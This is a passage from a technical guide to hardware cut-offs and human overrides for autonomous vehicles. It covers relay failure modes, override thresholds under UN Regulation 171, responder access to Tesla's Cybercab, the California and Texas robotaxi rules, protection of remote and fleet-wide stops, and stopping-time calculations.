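The chain makes a dangerous failure less likely, because a faulty unit needs to open only one of its two relays. But it also makes spurious trips more likely, because any of the 12 relays in the six-unit version can end autonomous driving by opening. A fault in the lighting interface has the same effect as one in the brakes. A welded relay is hard to find because it passes the voltage just as a healthy one does, but force-guided contacts on each relay would reveal it.

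### What research vehicles really disconnect

Builders use the words "emergency stop" for circuits that disconnect very different things.

| Vehicle | What the hardware cut disconnects | What slows the vehicle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRally | The throttle signal | The front brake, if a person or computer still commands it |
| OpenPodcar2 | Power to the drive motor | A brake that engages without current |
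| ETH Zurich's electric car | Power to all the actuators | The driver's foot on the brake pedal |
| ZeloS | Drive torque | Rolling resistance, unless it has a separate brake |
| Smart Shark race car | High-voltage power to the motors | Brake motors on their own low-voltage supplies |

In *AutoRally*, Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018) describe building a one-fifth-scale truck that weighs almost 22 kilograms and can reach 90 km/h. Its safety system has three layers. The first is a relay that disconnects the throttle signal when the operator triggers it by radio, when the radio signal deteriorates or when the truck loses power. The second is a separate radio channel that switches between computer and manual control. The third is a software stop message, which one button can send to every truck within range. The message goes out five times a second, so a truck at top speed travels five metres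 between messages.

Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that the truck has no true emergency stop, because a system that disconnects power from the actuators would be too large and expensive and would use too much power. The relay interrupts the throttle signal, which controls both the motor and the rear brake, with one end of its range meaning full throttle and the other full rear braking. Opening the relay therefore also removes any rear braking command, and the truck's response depends on how the motor controller handles a missing signal.

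*OpenPodcar2* (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete cut-off on a heavier but slower vehicle, a converted mobility scooter that can carry a person at up to 15 km/h. The experimenter holds a wired trigger, and releasing it opens a relay that cuts power to the drive motor. The motor's original electromagnetic brake engages when it receives no current, so releasing the trigger also stops the scooter. This process involves neither the driving software nor the control board's program. A separate software stop halts the scooter more gently when the electronics still work.

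This suits a slow scooter well, although the wire limits how far away the experimenter can stand.

*Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (Funk, Alatur and colleagues, 2017) describes a 500-kilogram electric sports car converted at ETH Zurich to drive autonomously. An emergency button beside the driver's seat uses industrial relays to disconnect all the actuators from power. If the 12-volt supply fails, extra batteries can run the autonomous system for about 15 minutes. They protect against a sudden loss of control, but they also let the computer keep driving after the 12-volt supply is cut, so the button has to disconnect the actuators from both sources.

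An electric motor applies the brakes by pulling the pedal with cables, and the driver can always push the pedal further. Pressing the button during an automatic emergency stop would cut power to that motor. The brakes would then release until the driver pressed the pedal, unless the motor's gearing held the cables tight. The team reported no accidents in 1,000 kilometres of testing, and found that turning the steering wheel was the best way for the driver to stop the system. The controller disengages when the torque on the wheel exceeds 7.5 newton-metres, then brakes the car to a halt. This is gentler than using the button because the actuators keep their power, but it relies on a working controller.

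*ZeloS* (Bohn, Siebenrock et al., 2025) separates the two functions more clearly in a 69-kilogram research vehicle with a motor at each wheel. A central watchdog orders all four drive units to make a safe stop if one reports a fault or an important message arrives late. Each unit also stops by itself if it no longer receives commands. Independently of this, a wireless stop system or a switch on the vehicle can activate *safe torque off*, which prevents the motors from producing torque. If the motors also brake the vehicle, safe torque off disables that braking too, so an operator with time to choose should use the safe stop first.

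In Formula Student, an engineering competition for university teams, cars with electric motors have a *shutdown circuit*, which has its own section in the 2026 rules. The circuit is a series loop of switches and monitoring devices that carries the coil current for the relays that isolate the high-voltage battery. Opening the loop at any point removes drive power, but a driverless car also needs something to apply its brakes.

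Smart Shark, the car that Tian and colleagues built for the Chinese competition, has a remote stop that shuts down the high-voltage supply and triggers braking. Its two brake motors have separate low-voltage supplies, and the second motor operates if the first does not produce enough hydraulic pressure to lock the wheels. The German reference design is better protected against a complete loss of electricity because it uses stored energy, while Smart Shark's brake motors need power to press the pedal.

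### Relays, transistors and logic on a chip

A transistor can replace a relay's contacts. It switches in microseconds rather than milliseconds, does not wear out mechanically and is much less sensitive to vibration. Many automotive transistor switches also measure their own current and report a short circuit or a disconnected load. But a power transistor that overheats or receives a voltage spike often fails as a short circuit, which is dangerous in a cut-off because the power stays connected. It also leaks a little current when off, and the usual type conducts backwards through a built-in diode, so two transistors are needed to block current in both directions.

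Switching speed rarely decides the choice between a transistor and a relay for a cut-off that a person operates, because a few milliseconds barely change the stopping distance. A transistor and a relay in series are a sensible combination for a circuit that carries a heavy current. The transistor switches off first, and the relay then opens without an arc and leaves an air gap. Because the two devices are different, a single cause is also less likely to make both fail closed.

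A cut-off circuit also needs logic to trigger it, and the simplest kind runs no software. Zhang's *Autonomous SAE Car* describes a race car at the University of Western Australia in which fixed circuits compare the steering motor's current and the brake positions with set voltages. If the driver brakes or resists the steering, relays cut the drive power and free the steering wheel. A software crash cannot disable this logic, but vibration could shift the brake motor from its hand-set position and produce false brake commands, and the prototype wiring was prone to short circuits. Zhang's redesign moved the electronics to a printed circuit board with a more capable microcontroller.

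Wen and Tan built a two-processor emergency stop on one chip. One channel runs on a conventional processor core and the other on a processor made from the chip's programmable logic. Each channel keeps two copies of its important data and compares them every millisecond. Every 5 milliseconds, it sends the other channel a 32-bit message containing a counter, a changing pattern, its status and a checksum. If a disagreement lasts 30 milliseconds, the channel enters a fault state.

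Each channel has two outputs, and their meaning depends on the combination:

| State | Stop request | Channel healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | Off | No |
| Running | Off | Yes |
| Emergency stop | On | Yes |
| Internal fault | Off | No |

A faulty channel sends no stop request, so a relay connected to the channels' outputs must allow driving only when both channels are healthy and neither requests a stop. Wen and Tan propose combining the outputs with an OR gate in a later version. If the gate combined only the stop requests, a faulty channel would have the same effect as one running normally.

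The prototype's outputs only light indicator lamps. The prototype has no combined output, no relay or transistor to remove power, and no feedback from such a switch, so its checks do not cover the part that would stop a vehicle. Wen and Tan suggest adding transistor switches that report their condition as the next step. They also note that comparing the channels cannot reveal a fault that affects both in the same way, such as a disturbance in their shared power supply.

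The two watchdogs are also unequal. A hardware timer restarts the conventional processor if its program stops responding for 50 milliseconds. The other channel's watchdog is software that runs on the processor it monitors and depends on that processor's timer interrupts. If the interrupts stop, the watchdog stops too, although the conventional processor's channel should notice the missing messages.

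### Electrical failures and their symptoms

*Welded contacts* are most likely in relays that carry motor current. When such a relay closes, the empty capacitors in the motor controller can briefly draw hundreds of amperes, and the contacts may bounce and melt together. Opening the relay also damages the contacts, because direct current sustains an arc between them as they separate. A relay that can safely interrupt 30 amperes at 14 volts may fail to do so at 48 volts. Welding shows up as a voltage beyond the relay after the coil has switched off, or as a missing test current at the next reset. Charging the capacitors through a resistor before the relay closes prevents most of the surge. Manufacturers' figures of millions of operations often refer to a relay switching little or no current, so they are a poor guide to this kind of wear.

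*Slow release* comes from the part that protects the electronics from the coil. When the current stops, the coil's magnetic field produces a voltage spike, and designers often fit a diode across the coil to absorb it. The diode lets the current circulate and die away slowly, so the relay holds on for longer. The delay before the arm starts to move is

t = (L/R) × ln[(I₀ + V/R) / (Iᵣ + V/R)]

where L and R are the coil's inductance and resistance, I₀ is its normal current, Iᵣ is the current at which it lets go, and V is the voltage that the protective part allows across the coil. Take a 12-volt coil with a resistance of 90 ohms and an inductance of 0.45 henries that lets go at 25 milliamperes. With an ordinary diode (0.7 volts), the delay is 7.3 milliseconds. Adding a Zener diode, which lets the voltage rise to about 25 volts, shortens it to 1.5 milliseconds. The slower release also makes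 the contacts separate more slowly, which prolongs the arc and makes welding more likely. An oscilloscope on the coil and the contacts shows the delay.

*Back-feeding* can keep a computer partly powered after the relay has cut its supply. If another device still sends it a 5-volt signal, current can enter through the signal pin, pass through the chip's protective diodes and reach the supply line. The computer may then behave unpredictably or keep an output switched on. The symptom is a few volts on a supply line that should read zero, or a faintly glowing light. Both disappear when someone unplugs the signal cable, so a bench test with the cables unplugged will miss the fault. Isolators that pass the signal without an electrical connection prevent back-feeding.

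*Stored energy* has a similar effect for a limited time. Suppose a 10,000-microfarad capacitor charged to 12 volts supplies an interface board that works down to 9 volts. It can deliver ½ × 0.01 × (12² − 9²), or about 0.3 joules. A computer drawing 60 watts would use this in 5 milliseconds, but a small board drawing half a watt could keep sending commands for 0.6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car would travel more than 17 metres in that time. The designer should place the switch after the capacitor or disconnect the command line as well. The relay itself opens promptly, so an engineer has to time the last command that reaches the actuator to find the problem.

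*A lost ground* is a break in the wire that returns current to the battery. If a relay coil loses its ground, the relay usually just opens. In a control unit, the current may return through a signal wire instead and raise the unit's zero level. If that level rises by 1 volt, the unit reads a 2-volt command as 1 volt. The readings may also shift when someone switches on the headlights or a motor starts. These errors are especially dangerous when a low voltage is itself a command. Soni and colleagues replaced the original motor controller in their scooter partly because it treated zero volts as fast reverse and a higher voltage as "stand still". The designer should choose a signal range in which zero volts means a fault.

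*A shared supply or connector* can defeat both channels at once, for example if a plug has a 12-volt pin next to the two coil wires. The relay in the earlier example releases when its coil current falls to 25 milliamperes, or about 2.3 volts across the coil. A path of roughly 390 ohms from the 12-volt pin would therefore keep the coil energised after the stop switch had opened. Salt water or corrosion could create such a path to both coils. The fault may appear only in wet weather, when the relays close normally but do not release. Separate plugs and fuses for the two channels help. The circuit can also test each channel at a different time by interrupting its supply too briefly to release the relay. If one of these test pulses fails to appear, or appears on the wrong channel, the wires are probably touching something they shouldn't.

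Resetting the circuit can set the car moving again even when every component works. If the driving computer keeps sending acceleration commands while the relay is open, the car will lurch forward as soon as the relay closes. The Australian race car has an "arming sequence" to prevent the throttle from activating immediately after someone enables the drive. A simple test is to hold a constant acceleration command, press the stop, release it and reset the circuit. The wheels should stay still until someone gives a new start command.

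Automatic restarts need the same test. In Wen and Tan's design, a person must press reset after an emergency stop or a detected fault, but a channel restarted by its watchdog can return to the running state by itself after 100 milliseconds. The other channel should keep the vehicle from moving, because it enters its fault state after 30 milliseconds without valid messages and stays there until a person resets it. That protection works only if the final relay requires permission from both channels.

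## Who can trigger the override, and how it is protected from misuse

A relay opens whether a child or a trained test operator triggers it, so the designer has to decide who can reach each control and what it does. An *override* is any action by which a person or an independent device takes priority over the driving computer. It may open a hardware cut-off, or it may just be a press on the brake pedal that the brake controller puts ahead of the computer's request. Five groups of people may need an override.

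| Person | Usual control | What it does | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Pedals, steering wheel, off switch | Takes back some or all of the driving | Brushing the wheel, or assuming that one action has switched off everything |
| Test operator | The same, plus a cut-off knob | Disengages the driving computer | Reacting late after a long, uneventful drive |
| Passenger | Stop button, touchscreen, phone app, door release | Makes the vehicle pull over or stop | Stopping it in a dangerous place |
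| Emergency responder | Telephone, voice link, any manual controls | Immobilises the vehicle or moves it | Assuming that a stationary vehicle will stay still |
| Remote operator | Commands over a radio link | Stops the vehicle or moves it elsewhere | Acting on an old image or on the wrong vehicle |

### The driver's hands and feet

In a Level 2 car, which the driver has to supervise, the ordinary controls are also the overrides. The approval rules for such systems are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe. The system may stay on during an override as long as the driver's input has priority, and the effect depends on the control:

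- **Brake.** If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control stops and does not resume until the driver takes a separate action.
- **Accelerator.** If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input takes priority, but speed control resumes afterwards.
- **Steering wheel.** Turning the wheel overrides the steering assistance, and the effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons. The system may allow small corrections, for example to avoid a pothole.

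It makes sense to treat the two pedals differently because a driver who brakes has often seen a hazard, and a car that sped up again when the pedal was released could hit it. A driver who presses the accelerator usually wants a short burst of speed. If they pressed it by mistake, meaning to brake, the override makes things worse, although the regulation does not let the system suppress automatic emergency braking. The National Academies note that manufacturers choose the position, width and length of the pedals partly to prevent this mistake.

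Turning the wheel overrides only the steering assistance. A driver who swerves around a ladder in the road may assume that the whole system is off when the car is still holding its speed. The car has to show which features are active, but a swerving driver is unlikely to look, so a sound would help. The off switch is less ambiguous because, after the driver uses it, no other system that continuously steers or controls speed may start automatically. The car therefore cannot switch to ordinary cruise control without the driver realising.

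### How hard the driver should have to push

The regulation's maximum of 50 newtons is about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Applied at the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, it produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. ETH Zurich's electric car disengages at 7.5 newton-metres, which would take about 39 newtons on the same wheel. The regulation sets no minimum, so manufacturers decide how little force is enough to trigger the override.

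A low torque threshold causes accidental overrides. An arm resting one kilogram of its weight on the side of the wheel produces about 1.9 newton-metres of torque, and a knee or a pothole can briefly produce more. The steering assistance might then stop in the middle of a bend without the driver noticing. A high threshold could leave a driver with weak wrists unable to take over. It also makes takeovers rougher, because someone pushing with 50 newtons against the steering motor will turn the wheel too far if the motor suddenly stops resisting.

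Considering both how hard and how long the driver turns the wheel reduces the conflict. For example, the steering controller could respond at once to 6 newton-metres, but ignore 3 newton-metres unless it lasts for 0.3 seconds, by which time the jolt from a pothole has usually passed. A car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time, which is acceptable for a gentle correction. A swerve would exceed the higher threshold and take effect without the delay. The right values have to come from tests with drivers of different strength.

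Sensors that detect hands on the wheel also help distinguish deliberate steering from accidental input, since torque on the wheel without hands probably comes from a knee or the road. They can also prevent a badly timed handover. For example, under Regulation 171, a system may not assist above the country's highest speed limit, so a driver who accelerates past that limit may lose the assistance. The regulation's example of a sensible precaution is for the system to keep steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

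The steering or brake controller should compare the driver's input with the threshold. If the driving computer did this and froze, the driver's input could have no effect.

### Three seconds in a Lexus

Keyless ignition shows how protecting a control against accidental presses can make it harder to use in an emergency. In August 2009, a Lexus ES 350 on loan from a dealer accelerated out of control near San Diego after an ill-fitting floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal. The car reached more than 160 km/h before crashing, killing the off-duty highway patrol officer at the wheel and three members of his family. It had a start button instead of a key, and the driver had to hold the button down for three seconds to switch off the engine while moving.

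At 160 km/h, a car covers 133 metres during a three-second hold. Drivers were also used to switching off the engine with a single short press when parked, which did nothing on the road. People in a panic tend to jab at a button, and repeated short presses don't count as a three-second hold. Nobody knows whether the driver tried the button.

In 2011, NHTSA proposed a federal rule under which holding the stop button for half a second would be enough to switch off a car. SAE International's recommended practice J2948, from the same year, suggests a hold of between half a second and two seconds. The federal proposal stalled, but Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, changed its design so that later cars switch off after a hold of about two seconds or at least three quick presses.

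Accepting quick presses is probably more useful than shortening the hold, because a panicked driver's quick presses would then work. An ignition button still needs some protection against accidental presses, since switching off the engine can remove power assistance for the steering and brakes. A cut-off that disconnects only the computer's command signals does much less harm when an attentive driver triggers it by mistake, so it can act on the first press. It should do the same thing whether the car is parked or moving.

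### Test operators and safety monitors

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fatal crash in Tempe, describes how operators started and stopped autonomous driving in Uber's test cars. To start it, the operator pulled up a red knob on the centre console and then pushed a silver button behind it. This worked only on a route that Uber had already mapped. To stop it, the operator could brake, steer, accelerate or push the red knob back down. Unlatching the seat belt also disengaged the system immediately.

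An operator needed two deliberate actions to start but could stop by pushing the knob down with an open palm, without looking for it. The accelerator is a more doubtful choice for an override. It lets an operator speed up to escape a hazard, but a foot that slips onto it both ends autonomous driving and makes the car go faster.

The seat-belt trigger makes sense as a condition for starting, and Regulation 171 also requires a fastened belt before a Level 2 system can become active. But an operator who unbuckles while the car is moving may be turning to reach something on the back seat, and immediate disengagement gives control to someone who is not ready for it. Braking the car to a stop, as in Uber's later patent, is a better response.

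Uber required operators to inspect the disengagement button before each trip, and to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal while the system was driving. These precautions don't help if the operator isn't watching the road. In the Tempe crash, the operator had been looking at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising each Model Y from the front passenger seat, away from the pedals. Notebookcheck's *Tesla robotaxi interface leaks on Model Y* showed a screen with two large buttons, "Emergency Stop" and "Pull over". Riders' videos also showed these employees resting a hand on the door-release button, which press reports described as another way to stop the car. Tesla later moved the employee to the driver's seat for motorway trips.

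A monitor in the passenger seat can stop a car that is about to pull out at the wrong moment, but can do little if the car is drifting towards oncoming traffic, because it then needs steering and a stop may leave it in the wrong lane. A touchscreen button depends on the screen and its software, so a monitor who has no brake pedal should also have a hard-wired button.

### A stop button for passengers

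Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. According to MarketScale's *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin*, passengers can ask the car to pull over through the touchscreen, a phone app or an overhead stop button. In imminent danger, they can also pull the mechanical door release, which ends the trip and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can.

The case for such controls is that passengers notice things the car cannot. They may smell smoke, see another passenger collapse, feel threatened by the person beside them, realise that the road ahead is flooded or recognise a driving error. Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026) lists complaints that Austin has logged about Tesla's autonomous vehicles, including one of travelling the wrong way on a temporarily one-way street. Calling a remote operator takes time, and in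 a wildfire or an earthquake hundreds of passengers may call at once.

The case against passenger stop buttons is that a robotaxi does not check whether its passengers are sober, calm or old enough to judge where it is safe to stop. A passenger may press the button as a joke, or stop the car on a bridge and step out into traffic. An attacker outside may also want the car to stop. In a shared shuttle, one person's decision affects everyone, and a sudden stop could injure another passenger, as one did in Columbus.

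Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, with a needless press on one trip in 2,000 and a real emergency on one in 100,000. These assumed figures would mean 50 needless stops for each necessary one. If every press stopped the car in its lane, the needless stops could easily cause more injuries than the button prevented. If the car pulled over instead, most of them would delay the trip by only a few minutes.

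This supports having two controls, as the Cybercab does. One is obvious and makes the car pull over, while the other takes more effort and stops the car as soon as possible. Trying to exclude unsuitable passengers would be a mistake, because a drunk passenger in a burning car needs to get out as much as anyone else.

A voice link can reduce needless stops. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules adopted by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires two-way communication with passengers in driverless vehicles. After a passenger presses the override button, the car could begin to pull over while a remote operator asks what is wrong. If nobody answers, the stop should go ahead, since a passenger who has fainted cannot confirm it.

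Passengers can have a way to stop the car without being able to drive it. Futurism reported in 2026 that a glitch had given Cybercab passengers access to an on-screen joystick for driving the car manually. The joystick was meant for others, including firefighters.

### Firefighters and the Cybercab

Emergency responders need to keep a stopped vehicle still while they work around it, and they often need to move it. Both are harder when the vehicle has no steering wheel. According to Axios, Tesla gave Austin's responders guides and training before the Cybercab entered service there in late August 2026.

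Tesla's *2026 Cybercab Emergency Response Guide* instructs first responders to ask the company to immobilise the car, by telephone or, if the voice link is active, through speakers on the pillars beside the doors. They should then "cage" the car by blocking its front, back and sides with obstacles its cameras can see, before disabling it. If nobody at Tesla answers, they should cage the car before touching it. The Autopian's *The First Responders Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* notes that the guide also recommends wheel chocks. A chock holds the car mechanically, whereas caging works only if the driving computer detects the obstacles and responds correctly. Responders should not have to rely on the computer after a crash.

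Moving a Cybercab requires Tesla's permission. Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet* tells uniformed responders to request control so they can briefly move the car to a safer place. Under the company's plan, quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, the responder then holds a badge up to a camera on the door pillar, and a Tesla representative checks it and unlocks the controls.

Those controls are on the touchscreen, and Austin's fire chief, Matthew McElearney, objects to them. He told NBC, as quoted in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026), that they need electrical power, limit the car's speed and take some training or "finesse" to use. Responders may be wearing gloves or have hands covered in sweat and dust, and the car may be damaged. He feared that the car would turn the wrong way when someone nudged it slowly, and he wants federal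 regulators to require a steering wheel. He also raised concerns about vehicles from Waymo and Zoox.

His objection about power is the hardest to answer. Moving a Cybercab under its own power requires a working radio link, an available Tesla employee, a working camera and a powered touchscreen. If we invent availability figures of 99, 98, 98 and 95 per cent and assume independent failures, all four would be available about 90 per cent of the time. Assuming independence is generous, since one collision can break the camera, screen and radio together.

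Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* reports that if a Cybercab's screen fails, responders may have to push the car and turn its front wheels by hand. Tesla warns in its manual that pushing the car when it is not in neutral or tow mode can overheat the motor and cause an electric shock.

A steering wheel would solve some of these problems, but it would also let passengers and thieves drive the car. A reasonable compromise would be a mechanical release that puts the car in neutral, behind a panel that responders can open. Responders could then push the car without power or permission, but not drive it. On a slope, they would have to chock the wheels first.

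### What California and Texas require

A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company running vehicles without a human operator on board to have a remote operator answer emergency responders' calls to its emergency line within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device through which responders can reach an operator within the same time. The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as a responder directs or let the responder move it.

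A thirty-second wait is reasonable for a parked robotaxi but too long for one still moving. At 10 km/h, a vehicle travels 83 metres in that time, so a firefighter who sees it rolling towards a hose or an injured person needs a control within reach.

The law does not require a vehicle to have an override system for someone physically present, but if it has one, the company must let police and firefighters use it and train them to do so. Heavy lorries are exempt from these access rules and from the requirement for a voice device. The California State Assembly's *SB 1246* describes a further bill that would require a manual override so that responders and tow operators could disable a vehicle, put it in neutral and turn it off.

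Under draft testing rules that the California DMV (2026) circulated in January, a company's plan should explain to responders how to approach the vehicle, recognise which mode it is in, disconnect its electrical power and move it off the road. At one stage, the drafting also included an indicator to show responders that a vehicle would remain stopped. The adopted deployment rules require an indicator inside the cabin that shows when the autonomous technology is engaged. This is less useful to a firefighter, who mainly wants to know whether the vehicle might move.

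California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must update their responder plans every year and report hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These reports could help show how often vehicles stop unnecessarily.

Texas introduced its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to operate automated vehicles commercially, as TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains. TxDMV's information sheet for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), lists six duties, including having a responder plan and a device that records data for use after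 a collision. None of the six sets a response time or requires a particular control. The department may act against a company only if a vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, which may be hard to show when a robotaxi has only blocked a street.

Responders in Texas also have many procedures to learn. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies. The department has proposed putting a QR code on each vehicle that links to its plan, according to a meeting summary on Citizen Portal. Using the code would take time and a phone signal, so a standard symbol and location for the stop control would help police officers who lack either.

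### The remote operator

A remote operator can stop a vehicle when nobody is near it, but has to judge the situation from camera images that may be a second or more old. The operator may also select the wrong vehicle from a list. The console should show the age of the image and require a matching vehicle number before it sends a command.

A remote stop should normally start a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the operator cannot see well enough to judge whether an abrupt stop is safe. If the driving computer does not respond, the command needs another route, such as a separate receiver that passes it to the backup controller, which would stop the car without the driving computer.

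California's deployment rules require companies to have a redundant communications network for monitoring driverless vehicles and to describe what a vehicle can still do if the link fails or deteriorates. Remote approval of individual manoeuvres depends even more on the link and on having enough staff, because the vehicle may be unable to continue until someone answers.

### False stops, jammed radios and whole fleets

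Anyone who can stop a vehicle can misuse that ability, and some of the methods involve no hacking. The Autopian points out that troublemakers could trap an automated vehicle by surrounding it with obstacles, much as responders cage a Cybercab. A vehicle that stops for people in its way will always be vulnerable to this. The company can only reduce the harm, by letting passengers call for help and control the doors.

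Under the California law, an emergency official can order a company's vehicles to leave or avoid an area, and the company must pass on the order within two minutes. The official may send it by "commonly available communication methods". A forged order could affect many vehicles at once, keeping robotaxis out of a district or sending them into other streets, so the company has to check where an order came from. Calling the agency back to check would use up part of the two minutes.

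Some remote stops, including the one on the AutoRally truck, open the relay and stop the vehicle when the radio signal deteriorates. This keeps the vehicle from running without a remote stop if the transmitter battery goes flat, but a tunnel, a passing lorry or a jammer (a device that blocks radio reception with interference) can also stop the vehicle.

The designer can choose how long a signal must be missing before the relay opens. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and one in ten fails to arrive, at random. If the relay opens after three missing messages in a row, the vehicle will stop about 32 times an hour. If the relay opens after ten, random losses will almost never stop the vehicle, but the relay will take a full second to open after a real loss of signal. A longer wait does not protect against a jammer, who can keep transmitting until the relay opens.

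Stopping when the radio signal is lost is sensible on a closed test site. On a public road, a lost signal does not mean that the driving computer is faulty, so the vehicle should usually keep driving itself to a safe stopping place. Jamming could then block a genuine remote stop, so the vehicle also needs a local control or an independent monitor.

Fleet-wide stops carry the largest risk. A company needs a way to stop all its vehicles if, for example, a software update makes them ignore red lights. But an employee's mistake or an intruder in the company's servers could then leave hundreds of cars in traffic lanes, some of them blocking ambulances. Cars can also get stuck without an attack. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis stranded at junctions with dead traffic lights.

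Requiring two employees to approve a fleet-wide command makes a mistake less likely. The company can also stop vehicles in groups and have each one pull over before stopping. These precautions delay a genuine stop. If ten groups stop at one-minute intervals, the last group drives with the defect for nine minutes after the first group stops. The company should be able to skip the intervals when the defect is dangerous enough. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1246 would require the company to immediately notify local authorities and emergency dispatchers of a fleet-wide emergency or system failure.

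### Drivers who deceive the monitoring

A decision window depends on someone paying attention, and some drivers deliberately deceive the system that checks this. In 2018, NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling the "Autopilot Buddy", a device that made a Tesla respond as if the driver's hands were on the wheel. If such a device defeats this check in a car with a veto window, the car may go ahead with its planned action while nobody is watching the road.

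Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse and unauthorised changes to a system's hardware or software. The car must monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking, mainly by tracking the eyes, so tricking one sensor is not enough to defeat the monitoring. The system must not activate if it cannot monitor the driver, and it must not take the car out of its lane if it temporarily cannot determine where the driver is looking.

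These checks can also penalise honest drivers. Sunglasses, low sun or an unusual seating position may prevent a camera from seeing the driver's eyes. Stopping immediately would create a hazard, so the car has to warn the driver first. The regulation also requires manufacturers to lock drivers out for the rest of the trip if they repeatedly fail to pay attention, at least after the car has had to begin a safe stop more than once. A lockout should take effect only when the driver has control or the car is stationary.

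### What protection costs

*Authentication* is a check that a command comes from an authorised sender. The sender uses a secret digital key to calculate a code from the message, and the vehicle checks the code before it acts. A counter or time stamp in the message lets the vehicle reject a valid command that someone has recorded and sent again. Each vehicle should have its own key, so that stealing one does not give access to the whole fleet.

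The calculation to verify a command usually takes milliseconds, which hardly affects the stopping distance. The greater risk is that the vehicle may reject a genuine command because a key has expired, a clock is wrong or someone has replaced a control unit without registering it. The company should test remote stops regularly on vehicles in service. It should also check commands that make a vehicle move more strictly than those that make it pull over, because a forged command to move is usually more dangerous.

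A *local-only* control has no connection to a network, so nobody can operate it from a distance. A button wired directly to the relay also needs no password or cryptographic key, and it works when the mobile network is down. However, it can't be used to stop an empty vehicle that is driving away, and anyone who can reach it can press it. An exterior button therefore suits a slow shuttle on a closed site better than a robotaxi that picks up passengers outside bars at night. A locked panel would deter pranks, but it would also delay a responder who didn't have the key.

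UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval in countries that apply it, and in the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management certificate, which is valid for up to three years, and must assess and reduce the risks for each vehicle type. An annex lists threats to consider, including forged messages, attacks that block communication and intrusions into the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in use and report to the authority at least once a year. California's deployment rules are less detailed. They require companies to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands".

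Regulation 155 does not prescribe how a stop command should work, so manufacturers must decide how to balance security against availability. Intrusion-detection software may block an unusual burst of messages as a possible attack when a remote operator is repeatedly pressing "stop". Urgent security updates can also take vehicles out of service, and a faulty update could disable the remote stop across the fleet. The hard-wired cut-off should therefore keep working when the security software has failed or is restarting.

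## Calculating how fast the cut-off acts and how often it fails

A hard-wired cut-off can work as designed and still act too late, or it can be broken for months before anyone needs it. A designer can estimate both risks on paper. The timing calculation needs only basic mechanics, but the failure calculation depends on rates that are often little better than informed guesses, so its results are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

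### Adding up the delays

Suppose the driving computer freezes at 50 km/h and the car holds its speed. Several delays pass before it slows:

- **Detection.** A controller notices that the computer's messages have stopped. In ETH Zurich's electric car, Funk and colleagues ran this link at 200 messages a second, so a missing message is overdue after 5 milliseconds.
- **Filtering.** The circuit waits to rule out a brief glitch. The emergency stop that Wen and Tan built waits 30 milliseconds.
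- **Logic.** Their processors run the stop logic once every millisecond.
- **Relay release.** The contacts open after about 2 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the part that protects the electronics from the coil.
- **Actuator decay.** The motor's torque dies away, in perhaps 50 milliseconds. This usually happens while the brakes are building up force, so it adds nothing to the total unless the brakes have to wait for it.
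- **Brake build-up.** The brakes need up to 0.6 seconds to reach full force.

In *The application of relay coil suppression with DC relays*, Siemens Electromechanical Components (1998) timed the release of an automotive relay with a 55-ohm coil at 13.5 volts. The relay released in 1.5 milliseconds with nothing across the coil, 1.9 with a diode and a 24-volt Zener diode, and 9.8 with a plain diode.

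The brake figure is a legal maximum. UN Regulation No. 13-H, the braking rules for cars, is available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. If the brakes rely on any power besides the driver's muscles, the force on the slowest axle must reach the required level within 0.6 seconds of the start of an emergency application. When the force rises steadily over 0.6 seconds, the car travels about as far as if the brakes had done nothing for 0.3 seconds and then worked fully. (At 7 m/s², this shortcut overstates the distance by only 10 centimetres.)

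With a plain diode, the total is 5 + 30 + 1 + 10 + 300 = 346 milliseconds. The brakes account for 87 per cent of it and the relay for 3 per cent. Adding a Zener diode saves 8 milliseconds, or 11 centimetres of travel at 50 km/h, whereas brakes that build up force twice as fast save about 2 metres. The Zener diode is still worth fitting to prevent the relay contacts from welding.

### From delay to stopping distance

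During a delay t, a car at speed v travels vt. If it then brakes at a constant deceleration a, it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it travels a further v²/2a. The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/2a

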